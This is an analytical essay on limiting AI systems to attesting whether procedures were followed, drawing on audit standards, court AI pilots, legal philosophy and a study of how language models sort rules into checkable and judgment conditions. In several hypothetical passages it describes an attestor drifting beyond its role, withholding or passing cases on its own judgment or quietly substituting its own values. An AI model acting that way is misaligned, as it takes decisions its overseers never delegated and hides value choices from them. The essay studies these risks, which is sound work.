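# Confining AI systems to attesting procedure

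## What it means to attest that a procedure was followed

Some proposals limit an AI system to reporting whether people followed a required procedure, and leave people to decide whether the result is good. Notaries, auditors and court clerks have long done this kind of work. Proponents hope software can take over part of it without also taking over the decisions that depend on it.

A hospital might use an AI system to certify enrolments in a clinical trial. Before a patient receives a first dose, the system checks that the patient signed the consent form, rather than a relative or a clerk, that staff took the required steps in the required order, and that nobody has altered the record since. If the trial's rules require at least 24 hours between the patient receiving the information sheet and signing the form, the system checks that too. It issues a certificate if every check passes. The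 doctors, the ethics committee and the patient judge whether the drug is likely to help this patient and whether someone so ill should be in a trial at all.

The procedure is the steps that the rules require before an enrolment counts. The substance is what those steps are meant to protect, which is a patient who understands the risks and agrees freely, in a trial worth running. The merits of an enrolment are the facts and values that bear on whether it is justified, rather than on whether staff took the steps. An attestation is a statement that a case did or did not meet specified conditions, with no opinion on whether the outcome is good or deserved. The attestor is the person or AI system that makes it.

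Role drift occurs when an attestor moves from reporting whether conditions held to deciding, weighing or acting on the merits. For example, a system might withhold the certificate because it rates the patient as too frail, although the rules set no limit on frailty. Drift can also be lenient. If a patient with no other treatment left signs after 22 hours instead of the required 24, the system might pass the form because two hours hardly matter. Many doctors would agree, but the system was not given the authority to judge how much an error matters.

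### Findings, verdicts and opinions

The hospital's system could produce three kinds of statement. It could report a finding of fact, for example that the hospital sent the sheet at 09:30 on 3 March and that the form carries a signature timed at 10:12 on 4 March. It could give a verdict that the case meets a condition, here the 24-hour gap. Or it could offer an opinion on the whole case, such as "this enrolment is in order" or "this patient gave valid consent".

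Turning a finding into a verdict is trivial when the condition is a number of hours, because it only takes subtraction. It is much harder when the rules require staff to explain the risks "adequately", because someone has to decide what is adequate for this patient, and two careful people may disagree (lawyers distinguish rules from standards in roughly this way). Even if every verdict is arithmetic, anyone giving an overall opinion still has to judge whether these checks are enough and whether one small failure should make that opinion negative.

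Accountants sell findings and opinions as separate services. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports only the results. The international standard for this work is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). It defines findings as factual results that can be objectively verified, which means that different practitioners performing the same procedures should get equivalent results. The definition excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations. An Australian standard, excerpted in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), defines an assurance engagement as one in which the accountant gathers evidence in order to express a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence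 in the information.

Keeping the two services apart requires careful wording. The IAASB advises practitioners to avoid the phrases "we certify" and "we verify" because they imply an assurance opinion. By that standard, the hospital's document should not be called a certificate. The IAASB also considers "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" an unsuitable procedure, since people read "reasonable" differently. Yet its model engagement letter includes a procedure to determine whether each contract worth more than $25,000 went through bidding by at least three contractors from a pre-qualified list. The result is a verdict, but it counts as a finding because the condition leaves so little to interpret.

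The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, makes an even finer distinction. In one example from its *AT Section 201*, an accountant counts the blocks of street paved according to contractors' certificates and compares the total with a chart of performance statistics. The accountant may report how many more blocks the chart shows, but not that the two numbers "approximated" each other, because that word implies a judgment about how large a discrepancy matters. If the parties want a tolerance, they must agree on it and the report must describe it.

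This arrangement works partly because someone else takes responsibility for choosing the checks. Under the PCAOB rules, the people who will use the report are responsible for whether the procedures are sufficient, and they bear the risk of misunderstanding the findings. But even in a job this tightly bounded, the accountant must use some judgment. The IAASB requires practitioners to refuse work when they know that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for instance because someone chose them to bias the reader. It also expects them to use professional judgment in responding to signs of fraud.

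Accountants use "attestation" more widely than the definition above. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements* lists examinations and reviews as attestation engagements alongside agreed-upon procedures, even though examinations and reviews provide assurance. According to a footnote in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (2016), state accountancy laws use "attest" with other meanings. The narrow sense, in which the attester gives no opinion on the whole, matters for confining an AI system.

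### Proposals for the courts

Courts are a natural place to try such systems, mostly because they have too many cases. In *Beyond chatbots*, the California trial judge Karin Schwartz (2026) reports having about 930 civil cases and a third of a research attorney's time. She expects more filings as AI makes legal work cheaper. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, likewise warns that wider access to justice may make justice harder to deliver.

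Consistency is a motive as well as cost. In a later article, *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026) argues for court-wide tools so that the quality of a review does not depend on how well a particular judge can prompt a chatbot. She wants to standardise the review but not the ultimate judgment. She also argues that legitimacy depends on the public being able to see that judges have not handed their responsibility to an opaque system. Paar (2026) gives a reason for leaving value judgments to people: a system that writes like a judge still lacks the evaluative skills and grasp of social context that judging requires.

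The simplest proposals concern paperwork. Judge Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, would run every filing through automated checks for procedural rules, page limits and deadlines. The remaining AI tools would stay locked until a human reviewer confirmed having considered the pleadings and completed a first analysis. At no stage would the system evaluate the merits. (The EU's AI Act makes a related cut, exempting some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task from its high-risk rules.)

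Texas courts already use software to check whether electronic filings meet minimum standards. The National Center for State Courts reports in *Improving document processing with automation* that the software was about 60% accurate at first and almost 95% accurate once it had learned from each clerk's office's data. The centre says this is better than the human rate but doesn't explain how the court scored accuracy. As the software improved, staff spent less time reviewing its output.

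The vendor File & ServeXpress sells that progression as a feature of *AI Clerk Review*. In the first phase, the software flags possible problems for staff. In the second, it accepts or rejects filings under criteria the court has set, although the company also promises that staff keep control of every decision. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control*, from another vendor, puts "lights-out" processing, meaning processing without staff handling, at 93% in Fulton County's courts. These are sales materials, but they show what the companies think courts want. Rejecting a filing over a missing signature is not a ruling on the merits, but it is more than a report. Near a deadline, it could cause someone to lose a claim that no person has read.

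Checklist review of default judgments is more ambitious, and the evidence on it is much better. A plaintiff wins a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so nobody is in court to point out defects in the plaintiff's papers. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt cases and have about four minutes for each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have blocked judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

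The team then built a "Default Assistant" around a language model. It splits seven legal requirements into smaller questions, searches the filings for evidence, and marks each question "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with quotations that the human reviewer can check before deciding. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. The students were new to the task and had ten minutes per case, so the result may not carry over to experienced court staff. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), describes plans for a year-long study at the court before any permanent deployment.

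Much like the hospital's system, the assistant gives verdicts on conditions and no opinion on the whole. But its conditions are less mechanical than they look. One requires sworn evidence to "substantiate" the charge-off balance, the amount owing when the original lender wrote off the debt. Trained law students applying the same written guidelines agreed on this requirement in 92% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.50. That falls some way short of the equivalent results that the accountants expect. Some of the disagreement must come from students missing a page in a 55-page file rather than interpreting the requirement differently, but the agreement figures don't show how much.

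Annotators for Worledge and colleagues could answer "Unclear", and did so 11 times in 8,400. When scoring the assistant, the team counted "Unclear" as "Not Satisfied", because the tool should flag anything that needs a closer look. When counting the court's past errors, they left "Unclear" out to keep their estimate conservative. Both choices are sensible and affect few answers, but the treatment of "Unclear" depended on which mistake the researchers most wanted to avoid. The assistant itself has no "Unclear" option.

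In *The agentic referee*, Schwartz (2026) places checklist review of defaults near the modest end of what she calls an "agentic spectrum" and proposes a use of AI further along it. In a dispute over which documents one side must hand to the other, an AI system would, with the consent of all parties, read the same motion papers as the judge, work through each request and objection, apply the law, and propose a reasoned ruling. Either side could object to any part, and the judge would decide the contested parts independently. Schwartz would exclude the most severe sanctions, and cases where one side has no lawyer or is badly outmatched.

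The referee goes beyond attestation because it proposes an answer to whether a party must hand over documents, which is the merits of that dispute. It also receives less human review. With the Default Assistant, a person reviews every requirement, whereas a judge looks closely at the referee's proposal only where a party complains. Schwartz concedes that much of the benefit would disappear if judges had to verify the entire proposal first. The American Arbitration Association introduced a related process in 2026, in which AI drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. Some judges dislike this trend. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, recalls his dismay at a March 2026 newspaper report that an AI pilot programme was helping judges to craft rulings.

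### Three questions, and the case each way

There are three separate questions here, and answering one does not answer the others. Is it possible in principle to separate procedure from substance, or does every useful check contain a value judgment? If the separation is possible, can developers build a model that respects it, even when the merits of a case strongly favor a different result? And if they can, will hospitals and courts keep the system to that role once it is cheap and usually right? The shrinking staff review in Texas, for example, is evidence about institutions, not about whether the software ever broke its rules.

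The first argument for confinement is that an attestation is easy to check. Anyone with the hospital's log can redo the subtraction, but a reviewer has much less to check in a model's view that a patient is a good candidate. People can therefore rely on a confined system without first deciding whether its values are good, and the value judgments stay with people who can answer for them. Humans also don't do the mechanical part reliably now. In 92 cases sampled at the request stage, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have blocked judgment, but the court had granted all 92. A narrow factual task may also leave less room for prejudice. When the researchers swapped in defendants' names suggesting different races and genders, the assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. Even a tool that only caught time-barred debts that tired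 staff miss would do a lot of good.

However, the judgment may just move to where fewer people see it. Someone still has to choose the conditions, and a trial can meet all of them while enrolling a patient who believes the drug is a proven cure. A doctor who sees four green ticks may stop asking questions. *The art of judging in the era of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a similar danger, "discretion flattening", in which a competent AI analysis makes one permissible outcome look like the only one, and the judge signs the order without noticing there was a choice. Schwartz is concerned with systems that recommend outcomes, so her point applies less directly to a list of findings, but reviewers in the Los Angeles study did sometimes accept wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right. The hardest problem is what the attestor should do when it finds something outside its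 list. Suppose the hospital's system processes a note in which the patient writes that her son told her to sign. If the system ignores the note, it certifies an enrolment that any decent clerk would have queried, but if it acts on the note, it has started to judge whether her consent was real.

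## Rule compliance: which rules can be checked without interpretation

The hospital's rulebook requires both a 24-hour gap and an "adequate" explanation of the risks. The gap is a checkable condition, meaning a fixed procedure can determine from stated facts whether it was met, without interpretation. The explanation is a judgment condition, which requires interpretation or weighing. If rulebooks consist mostly of deadlines and signatures, a system that attests compliance can check most of the conditions and leave the rest to people, but it can't check many if words like "adequate" appear throughout. Someone also has to sort the conditions into these two kinds, and the AI system itself may have to do this when there are more rules than people have time to read.

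### A settled core and an open edge

In a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller in the *Harvard Law Review*, H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and nobody needs moral reasoning to apply the ban to it, but people can reasonably argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Legal philosophers have used the example ever since, and Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) retell it in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. Hart claimed that general words have a core of settled meaning, which is enough to decide most cases, and an uncertain edge where someone has to choose. In 1961 he called this the "open texture" of law.

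Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule's boundaries open on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as words that are deliberately hard to formalise, because they leave room for context and changing norms. The paper also treats them as examples of what Hart called open texture, but Hart's own example, a rule banning vehicles from a park, was presumably not meant to be vague about whether roller skates count.

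Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, drew a different distinction in 1992, between rules and standards. As Rhodes (2026) summarises it in *Not Self-Decidable*, lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its content only when somebody judges the conduct. "Drive no faster than 60" is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is more worthwhile when the same question comes up often.

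Kaplow would count "No vehicles" as a rule, even though Hart considers its meaning unclear at the boundary. Lawmakers can also turn a standard into a rule by writing down a number, though the number fits the standard's purpose less closely. Struchiner and colleagues give the example of a drink-driving ban, which catches some drivers who pose no special risk after a drink and misses some who are dangerous sober. An attestor benefits because it can check a number, but the poorer fit burdens the people whom the number describes badly.

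People who turn legislation into software have reached a similar view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions requiring judgment need a human decision-maker. The Wolfram Language paper classes tax, financial regulation and data protection as tractable, and constitutional interpretation as not. Sorting whole fields of law this way is probably too coarse, since a single sentence of financial regulation can contain both a deadline, which code can check, and the word "material", which requires judgment.

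### Does applying any rule need judgment?

Fuller thought that Hart's settled core was an illusion. If Fuller was right, no AI system could certify compliance with any rule while staying out of questions of value. The argument goes like this:

1. The words of a rule do not settle, on their own, whether a case falls under it.
2. To settle that, someone has to ask what the rule is for.
3. Deciding what a rule is for, and whether this case bears on it, is a value judgment.
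4. So nobody can report that a person kept or broke a rule without making a value judgment.

Fuller supported the first two premises with an example in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller thought the ban obviously did not apply, because its purpose is something like keeping visitors safe and a truck on a pedestal endangers nobody. The third premise comes from Fuller's view of purpose. Struchiner and colleagues explain that he meant the moral goal that the rule serves, not whatever its author had in mind. Finding that goal is already an evaluative task.

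Hart's usual reply is that most cases fall in the core of a rule's meaning. That is true of many rules, but I doubt it answers Fuller, because his truck is a central example of a vehicle. If even a central example can escape the ban when someone considers the ban's purpose, then treating a case as routine assumes that nothing about it is unusual, and someone has to notice that this truck is a monument.

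A better reply is to dispute the second premise. Struchiner and colleagues describe the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's argument that a legal system can choose to follow the text of its rules even where the result seems wrong. Decisions become faster and cheaper. They may also be better on average, because moral decisions are complicated and judges who look for the best answer in every case will make more mistakes. People who disagree about values can also still predict what the rules require of them. Choosing to follow the text is itself a value judgment, but the system's designers make it once, so the person applying the rule does not have to make it again in each case.

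That is enough for attestation, because an attestor instructed to report on the text can state that there is a truck in the park and that a truck is a vehicle, and the town council can decide whether to exempt the memorial. Fuller's argument still applies to anyone who must decide what the rule ultimately requires. It also shows that the arrangement works only if there is a council and it meets, since otherwise the attestor's literal report becomes the decision.

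Hart's reply has another limit, which is that judgment conditions also have easy cases. If staff told the patient nothing, they clearly did not explain the risks adequately. But Rhodes points out that an easy case does not make a condition checkable, because someone still has to read and interpret it, even if every reader would reach the same answer. A language model can read, so it might handle the easy cases of "adequately" and escalate the rest to a person. To do that, it would have to recognise which cases were not easy.

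Ordinary people tend to consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether it was broken. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran about barking at customers. The volunteers then judged unusual cases, including a stuffed dog, a dog in a realistic pig costume, and a quiet dog in a purse that looked like a teddy bear. Across this and three further studies, both text and purpose influenced people's verdicts, but text had more influence. Snap judgments also depended on how blameworthy the person seemed, but this effect disappeared when the study design encouraged analysis. A reader who sees "rule broken" on a certificate may therefore take it to mean more than "the text was not satisfied", so the intended meaning should be stated on the certificate.

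### A speed limit in code

A speed limit seems like the best case for checking without interpretation, because both the limit and the speed are numbers. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they gave 52 programmers the speed record of a car on an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

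Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) gives more detail on the experiment's design. The programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks for the task. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers built a realistic set of speed limits to go with them. They split the students into three groups with different instructions, one of which was to implement "the letter of the law". The researchers also wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it aloud to the students who would work from it.

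Programs written to enforce the speed limit on the same drive issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) links the variation to choices such as whether a programmer coded the letter of the law, which counts every excess, or its intent, which tolerates minor ones. Programs that followed the letter of the law tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

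The programmers had to make several choices that legislators had never made for them. A sensor produces a stream of readings, so they had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or an unbroken run counted as one, and whether a longer run was more serious. They also had to decide how many offences to count if a driver drifted above and below the limit for ten minutes. Police usually allow 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit before they write a ticket, and the programmers had to choose between that margin and none. The car exceeded the limit on hilly stretches even with the cruise control set to the limit.

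Nobody had to answer these questions when an officer with a speed gun took one reading and made one stop. The rule became unclear when the instrument changed. The same could happen at the hospital. A nurse can easily confirm that staff followed the rule "Staff must stay with the patient during the explanation," but someone would have to decide whether stepping into the corridor breaks it before a system with second-by-second location data could check it.

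The experiment is weaker evidence against attestation than the range of tickets suggests. Comparing a reading of 63 with a limit of 60 requires no interpretation, and a list of the readings above the limit would have been a good finding. The difficulty was in deciding how many violations the list amounted to. The participants were also students without legal training, and I expect professional engineers who could consult a lawyer would differ less. They would still have to choose how to count violations, though, and the researchers recommended that a legislature or enforcement agency write the specification and test the result.

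In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that automation forces people to make every contextual decision in advance. One of their examples is the red-light camera, which often allows a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This is the same kind of leniency as accepting a consent form signed at 22 hours instead of 24, but someone chose the margin beforehand and it applies to every driver, so the camera does not have to decide how much an error matters.

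It matters who decides how a rule is turned into code. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's complaint that code-driven law merges enactment, interpretation and application, which removes the distance between legislature, executive and court. In the experiment, a student who decided that each reading was an offence did all three in one line of code. *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a parallel in the automated system for calling balls and strikes, where there is a deliberate gap between a seemingly clear rule and the way the technology enforces it.

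### Can a model tell which conditions are checkable?

People who write a specification in advance can sort its conditions as they write. But a company's AI agent may have to comply with thousands of obligations that a regulator wrote and nobody at the company has sorted. Before checking an action, the system then has to decide whether to settle each condition with code or pass it to a person or system that can exercise judgment. Rhodes, who works at the company Confidential Core AI, tested whether language models can make that decision.

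The test used 832 conditions from six collections. Two served as clear cases: IFEval, whose instructions a program can verify, and MT-Bench, whose open-ended tasks take judgment to assess. Two more came from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. One was the rule set of a working credit agent, and the last was synthetic. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) labelled each condition as checkable or as needing judgment. With variations in the instructions and wording, they produced about 22,000 labels.

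On the clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 for each pair. On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The formula uses the observed agreement, p_o, and the agreement expected by chance given how often each labeller uses each label, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The lowest figure comes from GPT-4o and Llama on 231 conditions. GPT-4o labelled 41 of them checkable, and Llama labelled 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. Their labels matched on 39 checkable conditions and 84 judgment conditions, or 53.2% of the total. Labelling at random at the same rates would give 41.8% agreement, so kappa is 0.114 divided by 0.582, or about 0.20.

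That sounds close to chance, but kappa could not have exceeded about 0.23 even if Llama's list had included all 41 of GPT-4o's, because Llama used "checkable" three and a half times as often. The two models seem to rank the conditions similarly by how mechanical they are, but with very different cutoffs for "checkable". Rhodes makes the same point in a footnote, reporting that four of the six pairs reached at least 78% of the highest kappa that their labelling rates allowed.

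No model is always the cautious one. The table gives the two kinds of error. Over-claiming means treating a condition that requires judgment as checkable, and under-claiming means treating a checkable condition as one that requires judgment.

| Model | Over-claiming, regulatory text | Under-claiming, regulatory text | Over-claiming, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
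| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulation and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Every model over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulation, which Rhodes attributes to the agent's rules looking mechanical. One of them forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. It reads like an instruction to look something up in a database, but the agent itself fills in the field, so a program that checked the field would only confirm what the agent had entered. Whether the customer gave explicit consent depends on what the customer said. Rhodes's explanation is plausible, but Rhodes did not test it, for instance by rewriting the same rules without the field names.

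Wrongly treating a condition as checkable by code is harder to detect than wrongly treating it as a matter of judgment. Suppose a system sends judgment conditions to a person and runs code on everything else. If it sends the person a condition that code could have checked, sooner or later somebody notices the unnecessary work. If it runs code on a condition that needs judgment, the code returns "pass" or "fail", and that verdict looks the same as one on a deadline. A more careful reviewer does not help, because the case never reaches the reviewer. Asking the model to escalate whenever it is unsure does not help much either if the model is confidently wrong about what kind of condition it has.

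Errors also add up within a rule. If a rule has five conditions and the system sorts each correctly 90% of the time, it will get all five right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Explaining the distinction to the models more thoroughly made them agree more often, but many of the new agreements were wrong. Rhodes tested a longer instruction containing a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the four models were not unanimous fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. The models were correct on 57.7% of the 71 regulatory conditions on which they newly agreed, compared with 88.8% of those on which they had agreed without the extra help.

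Rhodes acknowledges that those two groups are not equally hard. On the same 71 conditions, a majority vote under the short instruction was right 49.3% of the time, so the longer instruction improved accuracy. The improvement was too small to be useful, since calling all 71 checkable would have scored 74.6%. The result also depended on the choice of examples. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 75.9%, and the set of conditions that the models now agreed on changed by about a third.

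I read this part a little more favourably than Rhodes does. Of the 30 errors under the longer instruction, 29 were under-claims, so the models had mostly learned to refer more work to people. That is disappointing for a company trying to automate compliance, but it is at least a safe way to fail. I am more concerned about the credit agent's rules, where over-claiming was the problem. The longer instruction left the rate of disagreement there at 33%, as twelve conditions became unanimous and twelve others stopped being unanimous.

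Rhodes rejects the possibility that the models disagree because the conditions are borderline and careful people would disagree too. Part of the argument is that the models gave opposite answers without hedging, which proves little because the instructions forbade hedging. Better evidence is that some models reversed their own labels when Rhodes put disputed conditions into neutral new wording. Opus did so on 33% of the disputed conditions, against 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% against 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed no comparable gap. Rhodes concedes that some conditions have no right label, in which case a single confident answer from a model is no more useful.

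The over-claiming rates have wide margins of error because the credit agent's rules contain only 24 true judgment conditions. GPT-4o over-claimed on 17 of them (71%) and Opus on 7 (29%). The agent's own grading scheme labeled 20 of the 24 "both", and Rhodes counted those as judgment. I think that is the right choice for an attestor, because code that checks half a condition leaves the other half unexamined, but it makes the rates look worse than a stricter count would. On the remaining four, GPT-4o over-claimed on three and Opus on one.

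The correct labels for regulatory text came from another language model. To test them, a person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between the models was similar, with kappa from 0.34 to 0.48, but all of them now erred on the side of caution. They labeled 3% to 18% of the judgment rules as checkable, and 45% to 85% of the checkable rules as requiring judgment. The person classed only 20 of the 53 rules as checkable, a low share for a field that the Wolfram Language paper calls tractable.

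The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the provider has since retired the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used. Rhodes did add a newer kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, and it over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgment conditions. But that model had only 14 billion parameters, and it also classified 30% of the MT-Bench tasks as checkable, far more than any of the other four. Its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which might do much better. Someone should run the test on those models before relying on either answer.

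Agreement among several models is a partial safeguard. On regulatory text, when all four models classified a condition as checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but their agreement identified only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the agent's rules, they agreed on 41 conditions and were wrong about seven of them. Rhodes therefore uses agreement only to select candidate conditions, which a procedure called COVER then tests by running the proposed check.

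### What a forced reading loses

A system that treats "adequately" as checkable has to supply a meaning for the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this as a general tendency of language models. When a term has several legitimate readings, the model picks one and skips the process by which people would normally argue about it. The paper distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several distinct meanings ("harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm), from vague words, which have one meaning with a blurred boundary ("tall"). A definition can cure ambiguity but often leaves vagueness in place, so rules may still need interpretation even in a longer rulebook.

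The taxonomy sorts the losses by where they occur. The first group affects the people who would otherwise have done the interpreting. They stop deliberating over the case ("deliberative closure") and may lose the skill ("pedagogical erosion"), while the power to settle the word's meaning moves to whoever built the model ("displacement of interpretive authority"). At the hospital, a software company would already have decided what counts as an adequate explanation, a question the ethics committee used to argue about.

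The answer itself can also mislead. "Epistemic narrowing" occurs when an answer hides other reasonable readings, or hides that a case is borderline and fits no category well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for depictions of "sex acts", as a state law required. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, and a yes or no answer hides that. "Normative smuggling" occurs when a model replaces the user's values with its own in a form that looks neutral. This matters most for attestation, since people rely on an attestor because they think it has left the values to them.

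Other losses build up over time as many people use the same systems. An early reading becomes the fixed default ("interpretive lock-in"), or all models settle on the same reading ("monoculture"). Shared meaning can break down when different groups get different readings of the same word, or when a system gives a precise meaning to a word that people could agree on only because it was vague. People may also become less willing to tolerate open questions. Monoculture is a reason for caution when models agree, because four models that read "adequately" the same way could share a value judgment that nobody at the hospital would endorse.

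The taxonomy is conceptual and offers examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often these losses happen. People and institutions also reduce words to one reading all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit. They argue that models differ because they do it at great scale, because users often take the output as final, and because there is usually no identifiable author and no route of appeal. In one of their examples, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. A judge who chooses between readings has to give reasons that a higher court can reject. The chatbot also explained its "yes", but it presented a choice between readings as a fact about English.

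An attestor could avoid some of this by stating which reading it used and who chose it. Catching the borderline cases is harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation method in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and people review the cases where its verdicts differ. This should catch some borderline cases, but it will miss any where the model makes the same questionable judgment every time, and Rhodes found signs of that. Repeating each reading five times separated checkable conditions from those that require judgment no better than chance, although the comparison included only 20 conditions.

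### Material conflicts within three business days

Rhodes illustrates the two kinds of condition with the rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Suppose an investment adviser recommends a company's shares to a client. On Thursday 2 July 2026 the firm learns that the adviser's husband owns $8,000 worth of them, and on Wednesday 8 July it emails the client.

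The deadline can nearly be checked without interpretation, but someone has to decide whether the clock starts when the adviser or the firm learned of the shares, whether that day counts, and which calendar to use. In the United States, Friday 3 July 2026 was a public holiday because Independence Day fell on a Saturday. If the count starts on the day after the firm learned of the shares and leaves out the holiday, 8 July is the third business day and the firm is on time. A program that excluded weekends but not holidays would report the firm as a day late. As with the speed limit, a regulator can close each of these gaps with a sentence, which makes the condition checkable.

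Checking whether a conflict is "material" requires interpretation. Whether $8,000 of shares matters depends on the couple's finances, how strongly the adviser pushed the recommendation, and what a client would want to know. The regulator could replace the word with a threshold, say $10,000, which an attestor could check. This adviser would then have nothing to disclose, even if the shares were most of the family's savings, while a millionaire adviser with $11,000 of them would have to write to every client. The threshold might still be worth having if there are thousands of advisers and few inspectors. The regulator should make that decision, because it determines how many conflicts will be missed.

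If nobody sets a threshold and the system treats "material" as checkable anyway, it will invent something. It might search the email for the word "conflict" and pass the firm when it finds it. Rhodes warns of exactly this result, in which the code clears every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all. Or the system might quietly apply a threshold of its own, which is normative smuggling in the sense that Gur-Arieh and colleagues give it. (A system that supplies a missing premise without stating it is engaging in silent value completion.)

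Comparing the dates also requires interpretation, because the deadline applies only to material conflicts. If the firm had decided that the husband's shares were too few to matter and sent no email, there would be no second date to compare, and a system that checked only disclosure dates would find nothing late.

An attestor that keeps to its role could report that the firm learned of the shares on 2 July, that its compliance officer recorded them as a material conflict on 6 July, and that the firm emailed the client on 8 July, the third business day under the stated calendar. It would add that it had not assessed whether the officer was right or whether the email explained the conflict properly. This replaces a condition that requires judgment with one that can be checked, that a named person made and recorded the judgment. The substitution is honest as long as the report spells it out,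 and it gives a client or regulator someone to question, but it does not make the judgment sound. Until someone with the authority to disagree read the records, a compliance officer who recorded every conflict as immaterial would get a clean report each time.

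## Identity: how much evidence is enough

Identity is hard to attest because the hospital's system can't observe whether the patient or her son signed the consent form. It has a photograph, a document and some database entries, and someone has to decide how much of this evidence is enough. "Material" is hard to attest for a different reason, which is that people disagree about what it means, whereas they agree about what it means for the patient to have signed.

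### From a photograph to a pass

Suppose the patient signs at home on her phone. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider should check who she is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes these guidelines (SP 800-63-4) mainly for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. The provider first collects enough information to single out one person among the people it serves ("resolution"). It then confirms that her identity document is genuine and that its details agree with reliable records ("validation"). Finally, it confirms that she is the document's rightful owner ("verification"), often by comparing a live picture of her face with the portrait.

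Face-matching software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. Two pictures of one person can differ in lighting, angle and age, and some strangers look alike, so some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs showing the same person. The software makes a false match when it accepts pictures of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. To reduce both, the provider has to improve the system, for example with a sharper camera or better software.

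The false match rate is a poor guide to deliberate fraud, because testers usually measure it by comparing ordinary photographs of different people. An impostor may use the stolen passport of someone who looks similar, or feed a deepfake into the connection between the phone and the server. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to forged media in some way, and that comparing faces does not prevent its use. The share of impostors who pass the whole process can therefore be much higher than the software's false match rate.

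### How bad is an impostor?

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and the provider can choose between two settings. Setting A rejects 1% of genuine applicants and admits 5% of impostors. Setting B rejects only 0.2% of genuine applicants but admits 20% of impostors.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants rejected (of 9,900) | 99 | about 20 |
| Impostors admitted (of 100) | 5 | 20 |

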